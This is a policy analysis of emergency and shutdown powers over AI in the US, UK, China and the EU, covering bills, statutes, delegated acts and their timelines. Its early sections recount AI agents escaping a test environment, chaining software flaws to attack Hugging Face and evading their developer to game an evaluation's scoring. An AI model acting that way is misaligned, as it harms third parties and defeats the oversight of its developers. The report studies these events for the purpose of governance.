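In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* reported that they combined several software flaws, including one previously unknown, to attack Hugging Face in search of material that would help them pass the test. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dated the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

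If both House bills had been law, with their rules in force, neither secretary could have done much on 16 July, because an order has to go to a particular developer and nobody had yet identified OpenAI. The earliest either could realistically have issued an order was 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

OpenAI would have had to report to the Commerce Department by 23 July, because its agents had escaped its control. The commerce secretary could have issued a provisional order that day, or earlier if OpenAI had phoned. The agents' conduct fits the FRONTIER Act well, because they carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer. The scale of harm would have been harder to establish. Because the attack killed nobody, the secretary would have needed to argue that agents capable of such an attack could foreseeably cause a billion dollars of damage next time, and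 that the danger remained after OpenAI had contained them.

That argument could probably have supported a narrow order, such as one forbidding OpenAI from running those models in hacking tests until it had isolated them properly, but it would have been a poor basis for taking ChatGPT away from the public. If the company had received the order on 20 July and requested a hearing that day, the secretary would have had until 19 August to decide. Without a final order, the restriction would have ended by 26 August.

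Lieu said that the incident showed the need for his bill, but the homeland security secretary might not have been able to use it. The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a test. The government could answer that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, takes place in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs. This is the more sensible reading, since a test does not normally include breaking into another company. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the exclusion still applied.

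OpenAI could also have denied that the agents had an unintended goal. They were trying to do well on the evaluation, as their developer wanted, and METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. The government's better answer is that the bill lists altering safety restrictions without permission as an example of lost control, whatever the final goal. If the secretary had accepted that answer, a shutdown order could have followed as soon as the consultations ended, whereas OpenAI's own report would not have been due until 4 August.

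The fit is odd because the bill's draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The sponsors could easily fix this by ending the exclusion when a system gets out of its test environment.

If the Sanders–Casar pause had already been in force, it might have prevented the attack by stopping OpenAI from developing the models. It would have done less if the models had existed before the pause began and the agency still allowed companies to test them.

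### Vague triggers and political misuse

The FRONTIER Act sets no time limit for "impending," and reasonable experts disagree about which models could cause a catastrophe. The Kill Switch Act is even vaguer. Read literally, it would treat a customer-service agent that gives a refund against instructions as pursuing an unintended goal, although a complete shutdown would be disproportionate.

Some vagueness is hard to avoid because companies can quickly get around a precise limit, as Nvidia did by redesigning its chips, and nobody can list every dangerous thing a future model might do. But Congress could demand better evidence without making the trigger more rigid. The FRONTIER Act requires the secretary to apply published methods of assessing risk before making a formal finding, but only if the department has published any. Requiring the department to publish methods would give companies some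 warning and judges a standard for checking the finding.

What officials did to Anthropic in 2026 makes the risk of political misuse more serious. The FRONTIER Act would give its power to the office that sent the June letter. The secretary would have to send Congress each order within three days and publish final orders, which is an improvement on Lutnick's unexplained "until further notice", but provisional orders would not have to be public.

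The FRONTIER Act's limits on court review could make it hard to challenge a retaliatory order in time. Anthropic persuaded a California judge to block its blacklisting within weeks, largely by arguing that officials were punishing its speech. Before a final order is issued, the Act preserves only claims that section 8, or the secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A claim that a particular order was meant as punishment might not qualify. Judges would probably try to read the clause broadly, since they are reluctant to conclude that Congress has barred constitutional claims from court. Congress could remove the doubt by allowing emergency court review within days.

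### Shutdown switches as targets

TJ Marlin, who runs the AI security company Guardrail Technologies, supports the idea of a kill-switch law. But Marlin warned in Computer Weekly that a shutdown button at every major AI company would be "a prize" for attackers, who could steal it, forge a government order or demand a ransom. A false alarm could also shut down something critical.

Under the Kill Switch Act, officials would send an order and the company's staff would carry it out, so the government would not have a shutdown control of its own. Companies that host their own models can generally carry out such an order already, as Anthropic did with Fable within hours. The bill would add risk mostly through forged orders and through new controls that CISA might require for partial shutdowns. It requires CISA to consider disruption to critical infrastructure but has no rule on how a company should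 check that an order is genuine, which seems a serious omission.

Marlin also pointed out that officials cannot shut down what they have not detected, and that stopping an agent does not remove what it has already planted on someone else's network. The Hugging Face case supports his point about detection, because OpenAI did not discover the attack until a week after it ended. Better monitoring inside OpenAI might have shortened that delay, but faster orders would not have.

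### Copies that no order can recall

Both bills work best against closed models. An order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act together with them, but not an unrelated person who had already downloaded an open model's weights. The Kill Switch Act would apply only to companies that earn large revenues from offering the technology.

Foreign models are even harder to control. An August article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu described officials debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which were quickly catching up with American ones. An American secretary could perhaps stop American companies from hosting such a model but could not shut it down in China. Sanders and Casar would have the government seek international agreements instead, but reaching them would take far longer than issuing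 an emergency order.

The FRONTIER Act would still let the secretary block the release of a model's weights before anyone copied them, but the secretary would have to know that a release was coming. The bill lets a developer publish its report on a new model on the day it releases the model, so officials might learn of the danger only when it was too late to block the release. Requiring developers to give a few weeks' notice before releasing a frontier model's weights would fix this, although they would object to the delay.

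### The bills after the midterms

None of the three bills had become law by early December 2026. The House sent the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, to its energy and science committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Lieu pressed for his bill to pass before the end of the year. But House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress should not rush AI legislation, and the House was about to recess until after the elections, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reported. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September and stayed there.

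In a Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders declared AI a national emergency. The speech had no legal effect, because only the president can declare one. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, treated it as a preview of what Democrats will attempt in 2027. Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill in January. He will probably chair the Senate's health and labour committee, where he can hold hearings on AI, but his bill is before a different committee.

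Any bill that has not passed when the old Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then decide which bills get a vote in each chamber. That should help Lieu and Trahan, whose bills also have Republican sponsors, which gives them some chance of reaching 60 votes in the Senate. Getting 60 votes for a pause on advanced AI will be much harder.

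Trump could still veto any of these bills. In September he called it a "hoax" that AI will take over and destroy the world. Signing the FRONTIER Act would also limit his freedom to act against AI companies under other laws, which his administration had used twice against Anthropic that year.

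## Emergency powers for AI in Britain and China

Britain has a standby law that could cover some AI emergencies, but ministers have never used it. In 2026 a group of MPs proposed a power to shut down AI systems and the data centres that run them. The government rejected the idea and asked Parliament for a power to gather information instead. China has added AI to its national system for handling disasters, but its plans for responding to an AI emergency are more developed than its plans for anticipating one.

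### Britain's general emergency law

Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* allows temporary laws, called emergency regulations, to take effect before Parliament votes on them. It defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the United Kingdom or one of its regions, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare includes death, injury, property damage, and disruption to communications, transport, health services, or supplies of money, food, water or energy.

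The definition depends on the damage, not its cause, so a regional power cut caused by an AI system would qualify. Alarming abilities that a model had shown only in a test probably would not, because the emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen. The regulations must also be necessary and urgent, and existing law must be too slow or too weak.

The monarch normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if going through the monarch would cause serious delay. The regulations must begin with a statement that they contain only appropriate measures, are proportionate to the emergency and respect the rights protected by the Human Rights Act.

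Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as they reasonably can, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Even with approval, they last no more than 30 days, though ministers can then make new ones. An American national emergency, by contrast, continues unless Congress has enough votes to end it.

No government has made regulations under Part 2, even during the COVID-19 pandemic, when ministers relied on public-health law and on a new statute, the Coronavirus Act 2020, which Parliament passed in less than a week. A British government with a Commons majority can often get a law that quickly, and a new law does not expire after a month, as Part 2 regulations do. Ministers can also use Part 2 only where existing law is inadequate, which pushes them towards more specific statutes where they have them.

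Emergency regulations can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament can do, including banning an activity or confiscating property. Ministers could probably make a data centre in London disconnect an AI system that was attacking hospitals, or make a developer with British offices withdraw a model. They would have much less power over a company whose staff and servers were all abroad. The penalties are also light for a large company, because the regulations cannot create an offence that carries more than three months in prison.

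### What ministers could not do in advance

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that studies extreme risks, argued that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". It also called existing safeguards, which rely heavily on companies' voluntary promises, "imperfect and fragile", according to Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon.

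The think tank wanted the government's planned AI bill to include emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct what they do and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. Companies would also have to report serious incidents, and the leading ones would take part in regular tests of the country's readiness. The think tank based the plan on Britain's approach to biological threats, where the government tries to anticipate and prevent an outbreak as well as respond to one.

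The 2004 Act allows ministers to do a lot, so the claim that they lack the necessary powers is a little too strong if it means that they could do nothing. The claim is more convincing if it is about preparation, because the Act puts no standing duty on AI developers to report incidents or to keep a way to cut off a model. Ministers deciding whether an emergency was "about to" happen would therefore depend on what the company had chosen to tell them.

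### The proposed shutdown power

The MPs' proposal was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025. The bill would make many data centres follow minimum security standards and report serious incidents for the first time, according to Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres*. Labour MP Alex Sobel wanted to add what he called "last-resort powers". Eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives, signed his amendment, and the campaign group ControlAI backed it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

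Under the text published by Sobel (2026), in *Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, a secretary of state could direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that it runs, after finding reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- Someone or something has compromised the security or operation of a computer system that the bill protects.
- An AI system run by a data centre caused the problem or contributed to it.
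- The problem poses a "catastrophic risk", meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

Data-centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to obey such a direction, keep a secure channel open to the government and hold regular drills. The secure channel would reduce the danger of forged shutdown orders, a danger that the American AI Kill Switch Act does not address. Before reopening after a shutdown, an operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another.

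The minister would have seven days to give Parliament a report with reasons, and would have to try to arrange a debate in each House. Parliament would get no vote on whether the shutdown continued, and the clause sets no time limit. On both points, its safeguards are weaker than those in the 2004 Act.

The right to go to the High Court is also narrower than it first appears. It applies when officials step in, for example by closing the premises themselves, because they think an operator is breaking the rules or is about to. The court could then cancel or change what the officials had required, or order compensation. An operator that obeys a shutdown direction has no such right under the clause and would have to use ordinary judicial review. That seems the wrong way round, since the operator that cooperates gets the less certain remedy.

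Sobel told the Commons on 2 June that most people would be surprised that there was "no big red button" for a dangerous data centre. He said the power would cover AI-driven cyberattacks and the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres, and that ministers could use it if they had sufficient evidence that things "will go wrong" (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026).

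His text does not go that far. It requires a compromise that already exists, and it covers only AI systems that a substantial number of people in Britain, or providers of essential services, can use. A company secretly training a superintelligent model in Leeds would fall outside it. So would a model that escaped from a developer's internal test, as OpenAI's agents did in July, unless British users already had access to that model. (Sobel has introduced a separate bill to ban superintelligence, but private members' bills rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* pointed out.)

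Even if the clause had passed, the switch would not have worked until ministers wrote regulations and operators installed the equipment. Under the clause, regulations "may" give the secretary of state the power, but the clause does not itself grant it.

### The government's answer

Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that MPs debated the amendment, along with many others, on 16 June. The Commons evidently did not adopt it, because in early September the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the House of Lords, saying that the government still lacked a clear one.

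On 11 September the UK government rejected the call for an AI "kill switch". A spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026)). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, similarly thought that a country with its own switch would still be "steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US" (Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026)).

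This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a British law could prevent superintelligence, but a poor one to the narrower case for the amendment. If an AI system running in a London data centre is attacking the health service, stopping it there is useful even if other copies exist abroad. But if the attack comes from servers in another country, closing British data centres or blocking British users' access to the model achieves little.

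A better objection is the damage a shutdown would cause. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, told MPs in the June debate that Amazon and Microsoft hold an estimated 70 to 80 percent of the public cloud market. Hospitals and government departments might well be using the same data centres as the dangerous AI system. Sobel's clause would let a minister shut down the AI system alone, but it does not require the minister to try that before closing the whole data centre.

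Onwurah also mentioned the shutdown of Fable 5, which Britain had not chosen. Four days before the debate, Lutnick's export-control letter had cut off British users along with everyone else. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, later argued that a kill switch "only solves half the problem" while the country relies on foreign suppliers that another government can cut off (ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). Boost has a commercial interest in this argument because Civo sells an alternative to those suppliers, but the June letter supports his point.

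### A power to ask questions

In September the government stressed companies' own responsibility for safety, but on 12 October the AI minister told Parliament that Britain could not rely solely on those companies to assess and manage the risks (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He promised a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents (systems that act on their own). HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute are working on how to respond to such incidents, and that the government is considering how to learn from near misses.

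A week later the government proposed its own AI clause for the bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause would help officials find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Later regulations and consultation with industry would settle the details. The Lords added AI agents to the bill, and the Commons debated it again on 24 November.

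Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, thought in *Cyber security* that the clause did too little, because officials can gather information only after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. Miller added that when Onwurah asked the minister for an example of such an incident, he said he might have to write to her.

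Both complaints can be right, since the clause covers many companies but only in limited circumstances. A minister who cannot give an example will also find it hard to show companies what they must be ready to disclose. Still, officials would need information first in an emergency, and misusing a power to demand it would do much less harm than misusing a power to close a data centre.

By November, the bill had been in development for more than five years (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). On 1 December, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still described it as "upcoming". The day before, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had announced an AI Cabinet committee and called for international agreement that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong "and step in", according to 10 Downing Street's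 *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. To intervene with a model that runs in Britain, ministers would still have to rely mainly on the unused 2004 law.

### China's four phases

China's Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, divides emergency management into prevention, warning, response and recovery. Officials grade most kinds of emergency by severity and issue warnings in four colours, from blue to red. The same structure covers floods, industrial accidents and epidemics.

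The government began to extend this system to AI in 2025. A revised national emergency plan, published that February, listed AI safety among the risks the state must prepare for. In April President Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that China needed systems for monitoring AI, warning of risks and responding to emergencies. In September a national standards committee issued guidance on how companies that offer generative AI should handle security incidents. The guidance is not a statute, but regulators can already order a company to suspend a public AI service that breaks the rules.

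The first two phases, preventing a catastrophe and warning of one, are less developed. Both require officials to know which abilities make a model dangerous, who tests for them and what result should trigger action. Flood officials can watch the level of a river, but nobody has an agreed measure of how close a model is to helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

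*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposed filling this gap with frontier safety policies, which several leading developers outside China had already adopted. In such a policy, a developer names the dangerous abilities it will test for before releasing a model and decides in advance what it will do if the model has them. For example, a company might promise to protect a model's weights more strictly once the model can give real help to an inexperienced attacker. The tests would support the prevention phase, and a result above a set threshold could serve as the warning.

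The proposal fits China's system well because both rely on grading dangers and planning responses in advance. Its weakness is that developers write these policies themselves and can set the thresholds high or change them under commercial pressure. Chinese regulators could deal with this by making the policies compulsory and checking the tests, but they would then need staff who understand the models about as well as the developers do.

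### Who could act, and who could stop them

| | Civil Contingencies Act | Sobel's amendment | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may act | The monarch on ministers' advice, or a senior minister alone if delay would be serious | The secretary of state, once regulations are in place | Local governments in their own areas; the State Council, China's cabinet, for the gravest cases |
| Who may stop it | Parliament, within seven days; the courts | The courts, with a special High Court procedure in some cases | In practice, higher officials |
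| Technical means | None required in advance | Shutdown equipment, secure channels and drills | Established state control over networks and online services |

China could probably act fastest. A Chinese company can in principle sue an agency over an order, but the order normally stays in force during the case, and the courts answer to the Communist Party. The government has also used shutdowns before, blocking most internet access across Xinjiang for about ten months after riots there in July 2009. The shutdown shows how quickly officials can use such a power, and how long they can keep using it when no parliament or independent court can stop them.

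Neither British nor Chinese law yet requires operators to practise stopping a single model inside a large data centre, which takes more precision than disconnecting a region. Sobel's drills would have helped Britain with this. In China, several leading developers also publish their models' weights, and the government could not recall those by order.

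## How the European Commission can update the AI Act without a new law

The European Union has a general AI law, the AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses in areas such as hiring and policing, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, expected some details to go out of date quickly, so they let the European Commission, the EU's executive, change them without a new law. Using this power takes months, and the Commission has so far used it mainly to set procedures.

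### Delegated acts and implementing acts

An EU law can let the Commission adopt two kinds of measure. Delegated acts, under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, amend or add to "non-essential" parts of the law, and Parliament or the Council can block them. Implementing acts, under Article 291, set uniform conditions for applying the law but cannot change it, and a committee of national officials supervises them.

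The treaties only make these powers possible, and the AI Act has to grant each one. The main ones are below.

| What the Commission can set or change | Instrument | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The computation threshold above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk | Delegated act | The change must be necessary to reflect the state of the art |
| The criteria for designating other models as posing systemic risk | Delegated act | The basic test stays in the Act |
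| The list of high-risk uses | Delegated act | New uses must fall within areas the Act already lists |
| What developers must put in their technical documentation | Delegated act | Changes must respond to technical progress |
| Procedures for evaluating models and fining their developers | Implementing act | The Act fixes the offences and the maximum fines |
| Rules for regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI under supervision | Implementing act | The Act says what the rules must cover |

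Until July 2026, the Commission could also use implementing acts to approve codes of practice, which are voluntary documents that explain how companies can comply with the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed that power because the codes have limited legal effect. The Commission now only publishes its assessment of whether a code is adequate. If it finds a code on labelling AI-generated content inadequate, it can still impose common rules by implementing act.

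### Changing the computation threshold

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's reporting order. By the rule of thumb used earlier, a model with 100 billion parameters would cross the Act's threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Its developer would then have to test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

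*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

Suppose the Commission decided in January 2027 to raise the threshold to 10^26. Article 97 of the Act sets most of the procedure (see the European Commission's *Article 97* for the current text).

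1. **Drafting and consultation.** The Commission must consult experts chosen by each member state. Parliament and the Council receive the documents at the same time, and their own experts can attend the meetings. The Commission would normally also publish a draft for about four weeks of public comment. All this would probably take at least four months.
2. **Adoption.** The Commission adopts the act and immediately notifies Parliament and the Council. The new threshold has no legal effect yet.
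3. **Objection period.** Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If both say earlier that they won't object, the act can go ahead at once.
4. **Publication.** The act appears in the EU's Official Journal and usually takes effect 20 days later. Allowing for preparation, this adds about a month.

The total is about eight months, or eleven if either institution extends the objection period, so the new threshold would apply from September or December 2027. Early clearance could cut the total to about six months, but the four months allowed for drafting is optimistic because the threshold determines which companies face the strictest rules. By contrast, Lutnick's letter bound Anthropic on the day it arrived.

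The delay matters less than it might seem, because exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. According to Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold by an ordinary decision, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. If a small, efficiently trained model turned out to be dangerous, the Commission could therefore act against it without changing the threshold for everyone. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can also argue that it poses no systemic risk. An outdated threshold mostly causes extra paperwork, although it could also spread the Commission's few evaluators over too many models.

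Updating the threshold often, such as every year, would keep it closer to the technology but make planning harder for developers. Training a large model takes months, and a developer needs to know beforehand which rules will apply to the model.

### An implementing act in practice

The best example of the other procedure is the act that sets out how the Commission evaluates models and fines their developers. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission* that the Commission was already drafting the act on 2 December 2025, and that national officials were due to discuss the procedures on 15 December. The Commission took public comments on a draft from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to the law firm CMS (2026).

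The draft then went to the AI Act's committee, which the Commission chairs and where each member state has a representative. The committee approves a draft by qualified majority, at least 15 of the 27 member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If a qualified majority opposes the draft, the Commission cannot adopt it but can revise it or go to an appeal committee. If there is no qualified majority either way, the Commission can usually adopt the draft, with exceptions for some subjects such as human health and safety. Parliament cannot veto a draft, and if it objects that one exceeds the Commission's powers, the Commission only has to reconsider.

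The committee approved this act, and the Commission adopted it on 20 July. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The process took at least eight months, including five after the draft was published. The Commission's power to investigate and fine model developers had begun on 2 August, eight days before the detailed procedures took effect.

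The final text, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights and source code, and to the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can also make a developer switch off logs that would show how officials are testing the model. Companies have at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings that could lead to a fine, and the Commission does not have to consider late replies.

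### What happens in an emergency

Some EU laws let the Commission put a delegated act into effect immediately and let Parliament and the Council object afterwards. The EU's 2016 animal-health law does this, for example, because a disease can spread during a three-month wait. Article 97 of the AI Act has no such procedure, and the Act does not use the EU's general procedure for urgent implementing acts, which take effect before the committee votes.

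The Commission can, however, act urgently against a single company. Under Article 5(3) of the July regulation, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission does not have to open formal proceedings first, but it must find that the developer appears to have broken the Act, so it could not use this power against a developer that had followed every rule and still produced a dangerous model.

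A company might challenge the Commission's power to block a model before proceedings begin. Article 291 lets the Commission set conditions for applying a law, and the AI Act authorised it to write "detailed arrangements" and safeguards for proceedings, but this power looks like more than a procedural detail. In the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, Parliament and the Council wrote the power to order interim measures into the law itself. The Commission's best answer is that the AI Act already lets it ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a developer that refuses, so the regulation only settles when it can use an existing power. That argument is reasonable, but a court might still ask why the legislators provided for interim orders in the Digital Services Act and not in the AI Act.

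The Commission may also lack the people to use its powers quickly. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that "Europe's response to it has been silence" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The criticism is a little unfair, because the Commission could not yet fine anyone. A quicker way to amend the Act would not have helped either, because officials needed to find out what had happened and decide whether OpenAI had broken an existing rule.

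### What the Commission cannot change

The Commission cannot use a delegated act to change the essential elements of a law. The AI Act does not label its essential elements, but the list of delegated powers in Article 97 shows which parts the legislators treated as non-essential. The Commission can add a use of AI in hiring to the high-risk list, because employment is already one of the areas covered. It cannot add a new area, ban another practice, raise the maximum fines or change when a chapter starts to apply.

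The delegated powers are also limited in time, but only weakly. Most last five years from 1 August 2024, and those added by the Omnibus last five years from 27 July 2026. They renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends. This is close to the reverse of a normal sunset clause, under which a power ends unless someone votes to keep it.

Parliament or the Council can also revoke a delegated power at any time. This stops the Commission from using the power again but leaves its existing acts in force. If Parliament disliked a new threshold but had missed the period for objecting, revoking the power would not remove it. Parliament would have to persuade the Commission to change the threshold while it still had the power, or get a new law passed, which normally only the Commission can propose.

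### How much control Parliament and governments have

This is arguably democratic control, because elected legislators chose which parts of the Act the Commission could alter. Their experts can follow the drafting, and the legislators have months to stop a delegated act before it binds anyone. American officials gave neither Congress nor the public a comparable chance to stop the export-control letter to Anthropic.

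The veto is hard to use, however. To object, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, which is 361 of 720, regardless of how many vote. It also has to accept or reject the whole act. If members thought 10^26 was too high but agreed that 10^25 was too low, they could not substitute a number in between. They could threaten to object and hope that the Commission would offer a compromise. This gives them some influence, mostly before adoption and out of public view.

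A veto also cannot make the Commission act. Where a law sets no deadline, the Commission can decide when to adopt a delegated or implementing act, as LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) explained. Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reported that an internal list from February 2026 put a review of the computation threshold among the year's priorities, but moved the criteria for designating models with systemic risk and a method for measuring energy use to a lower priority. Parliament and the Council did not vote on that list.

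Legislators could sue the Commission for failing to act. Sweden won such a case in 2015, after the Commission missed a legal deadline for delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals. A case over the AI Act's threshold would be harder to win. Article 51(3), as reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary", and the Commission could argue that no update was necessary yet. A fixed date for reviewing the threshold would give legislators more control than a longer objection period.

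Parliament has even less control over implementing acts, although the July regulation contains the power to keep a model off the market. National governments can vote these acts down in committee, but the directly elected Parliament can't.

### What the Commission has adopted

As of late November 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted any delegated acts under the AI Act, including any that would update the threshold, the high-risk list or the documentation annexes.

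The Commission had done more with implementing acts. In March 2025 it adopted the rules for setting up the scientific panel. It then took comments on draft rules for regulatory sandboxes until 30 December 2025, according to CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes*. The act on evaluating and fining model developers followed in July 2026. By November the Commission had drafted a similar act for AI systems, meaning the products built on models. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, broadly supported that draft in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), but asked for better protection for outsiders who give the Commission information.

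Delegated acts should follow in 2027, because the Omnibus set a deadline for some. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where companies can skip some of the AI Act's high-risk duties because other EU product laws already give equal or better protection. It must also add AI requirements to the EU's machinery law in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council will have two months to object to the machinery changes, extendable by two more. Legislators could therefore shorten the AI Act's three-month objection period.

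### The Digital Omnibus

The biggest change to the AI Act so far came through ordinary legislation. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed to comply were late, so the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 to delay the duties. Its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, said the proposal was "not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

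Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, which the Commission welcomed in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). Parliament voted for the text on 16 June and the Council approved it on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

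The Omnibus took 250 days from proposal to effect. The implementing act on evaluations and fines took at least 251 days, counting from the report that the Commission was drafting it, but this count includes drafting time and the Omnibus count does not. Counting only from the published texts, the implementing act took 151 days, so the supposedly quick procedure saved only about three months. A delegated act with a full objection period might save less.

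The Omnibus was unusually fast for an EU law. The AI Act took more than three years from first draft to adoption. Legislators had a strong reason to hurry in 2026, because companies would otherwise have faced duties without the standards they needed to meet them. Many businesses also wanted the delay. A proposal to put stricter duties on powerful companies would probably meet more opposition and have no deadline to force a decision. The new ban on AI systems that make abusive images shows that the EU can also tighten the rules quickly, but few politicians would want to defend those systems.

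The delegated procedure is therefore more useful for making updates routine than fast. The Commission can change one number without assembling a majority for a new law or reopening arguments about the rest of the Act, but it still has to decide to make the change. Between November 2025 and July 2026, it could have proposed a new computation threshold in the Omnibus or prepared a delegated act alongside it. The Omnibus left the threshold unchanged at 10^25.

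## How long it takes for a signed order to bind anyone

Most clauses of an executive order instruct agencies, so the order's date is a poor guide to when a company has to do anything. *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists 150 requirements in Biden's October 2023 order, all of them tasks for federal bodies. Even section 4.2, the part that mattered most to AI developers, only directed the commerce secretary to require companies to report. No company had to report until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent out its survey.

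### Three ways to count

The implementation lag is the time from signature to the first duty that binds a private party, even a single company. A general rule, which the government can enforce against everyone in the same position, usually takes longer. Public evidence that companies complied can take longer still.

The table gives the first two intervals in days. For rules, the count starts on the day the agency released the text, and for EU measures, on the day the Commission adopted them.

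| Instrument | Start | First duty on a private party | General enforceable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to Nvidia on AI chips | 26 August 2022 | Same day | Day 42, under the October chip rule |
| First chip controls | 7 October 2022 | Day 0 to day 14, depending on the provision | The same days |
| Biden's AI order | 30 October 2023 | Day 88 | None; BIS proposed one on day 317 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | 13 January 2025 | Planned for day 122; BIS gave up enforcing it on day 120 | None in practice |
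| Order against state AI laws | 11 December 2025 | None by late November 2026 | None |
| Order on voluntary model review | 2 June 2026 | None; officials had 60 days to write a framework | None |
| Letter to Anthropic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June 2026 | Same day | None by early December 2026 |
| EU implementing act on evaluating and fining model developers | 20 July 2026 | Day 21 | Day 21 |
| EU delegated act on the computation threshold | Not yet adopted | About four months after adoption, or seven if Parliament or the Council takes extra time | The same |

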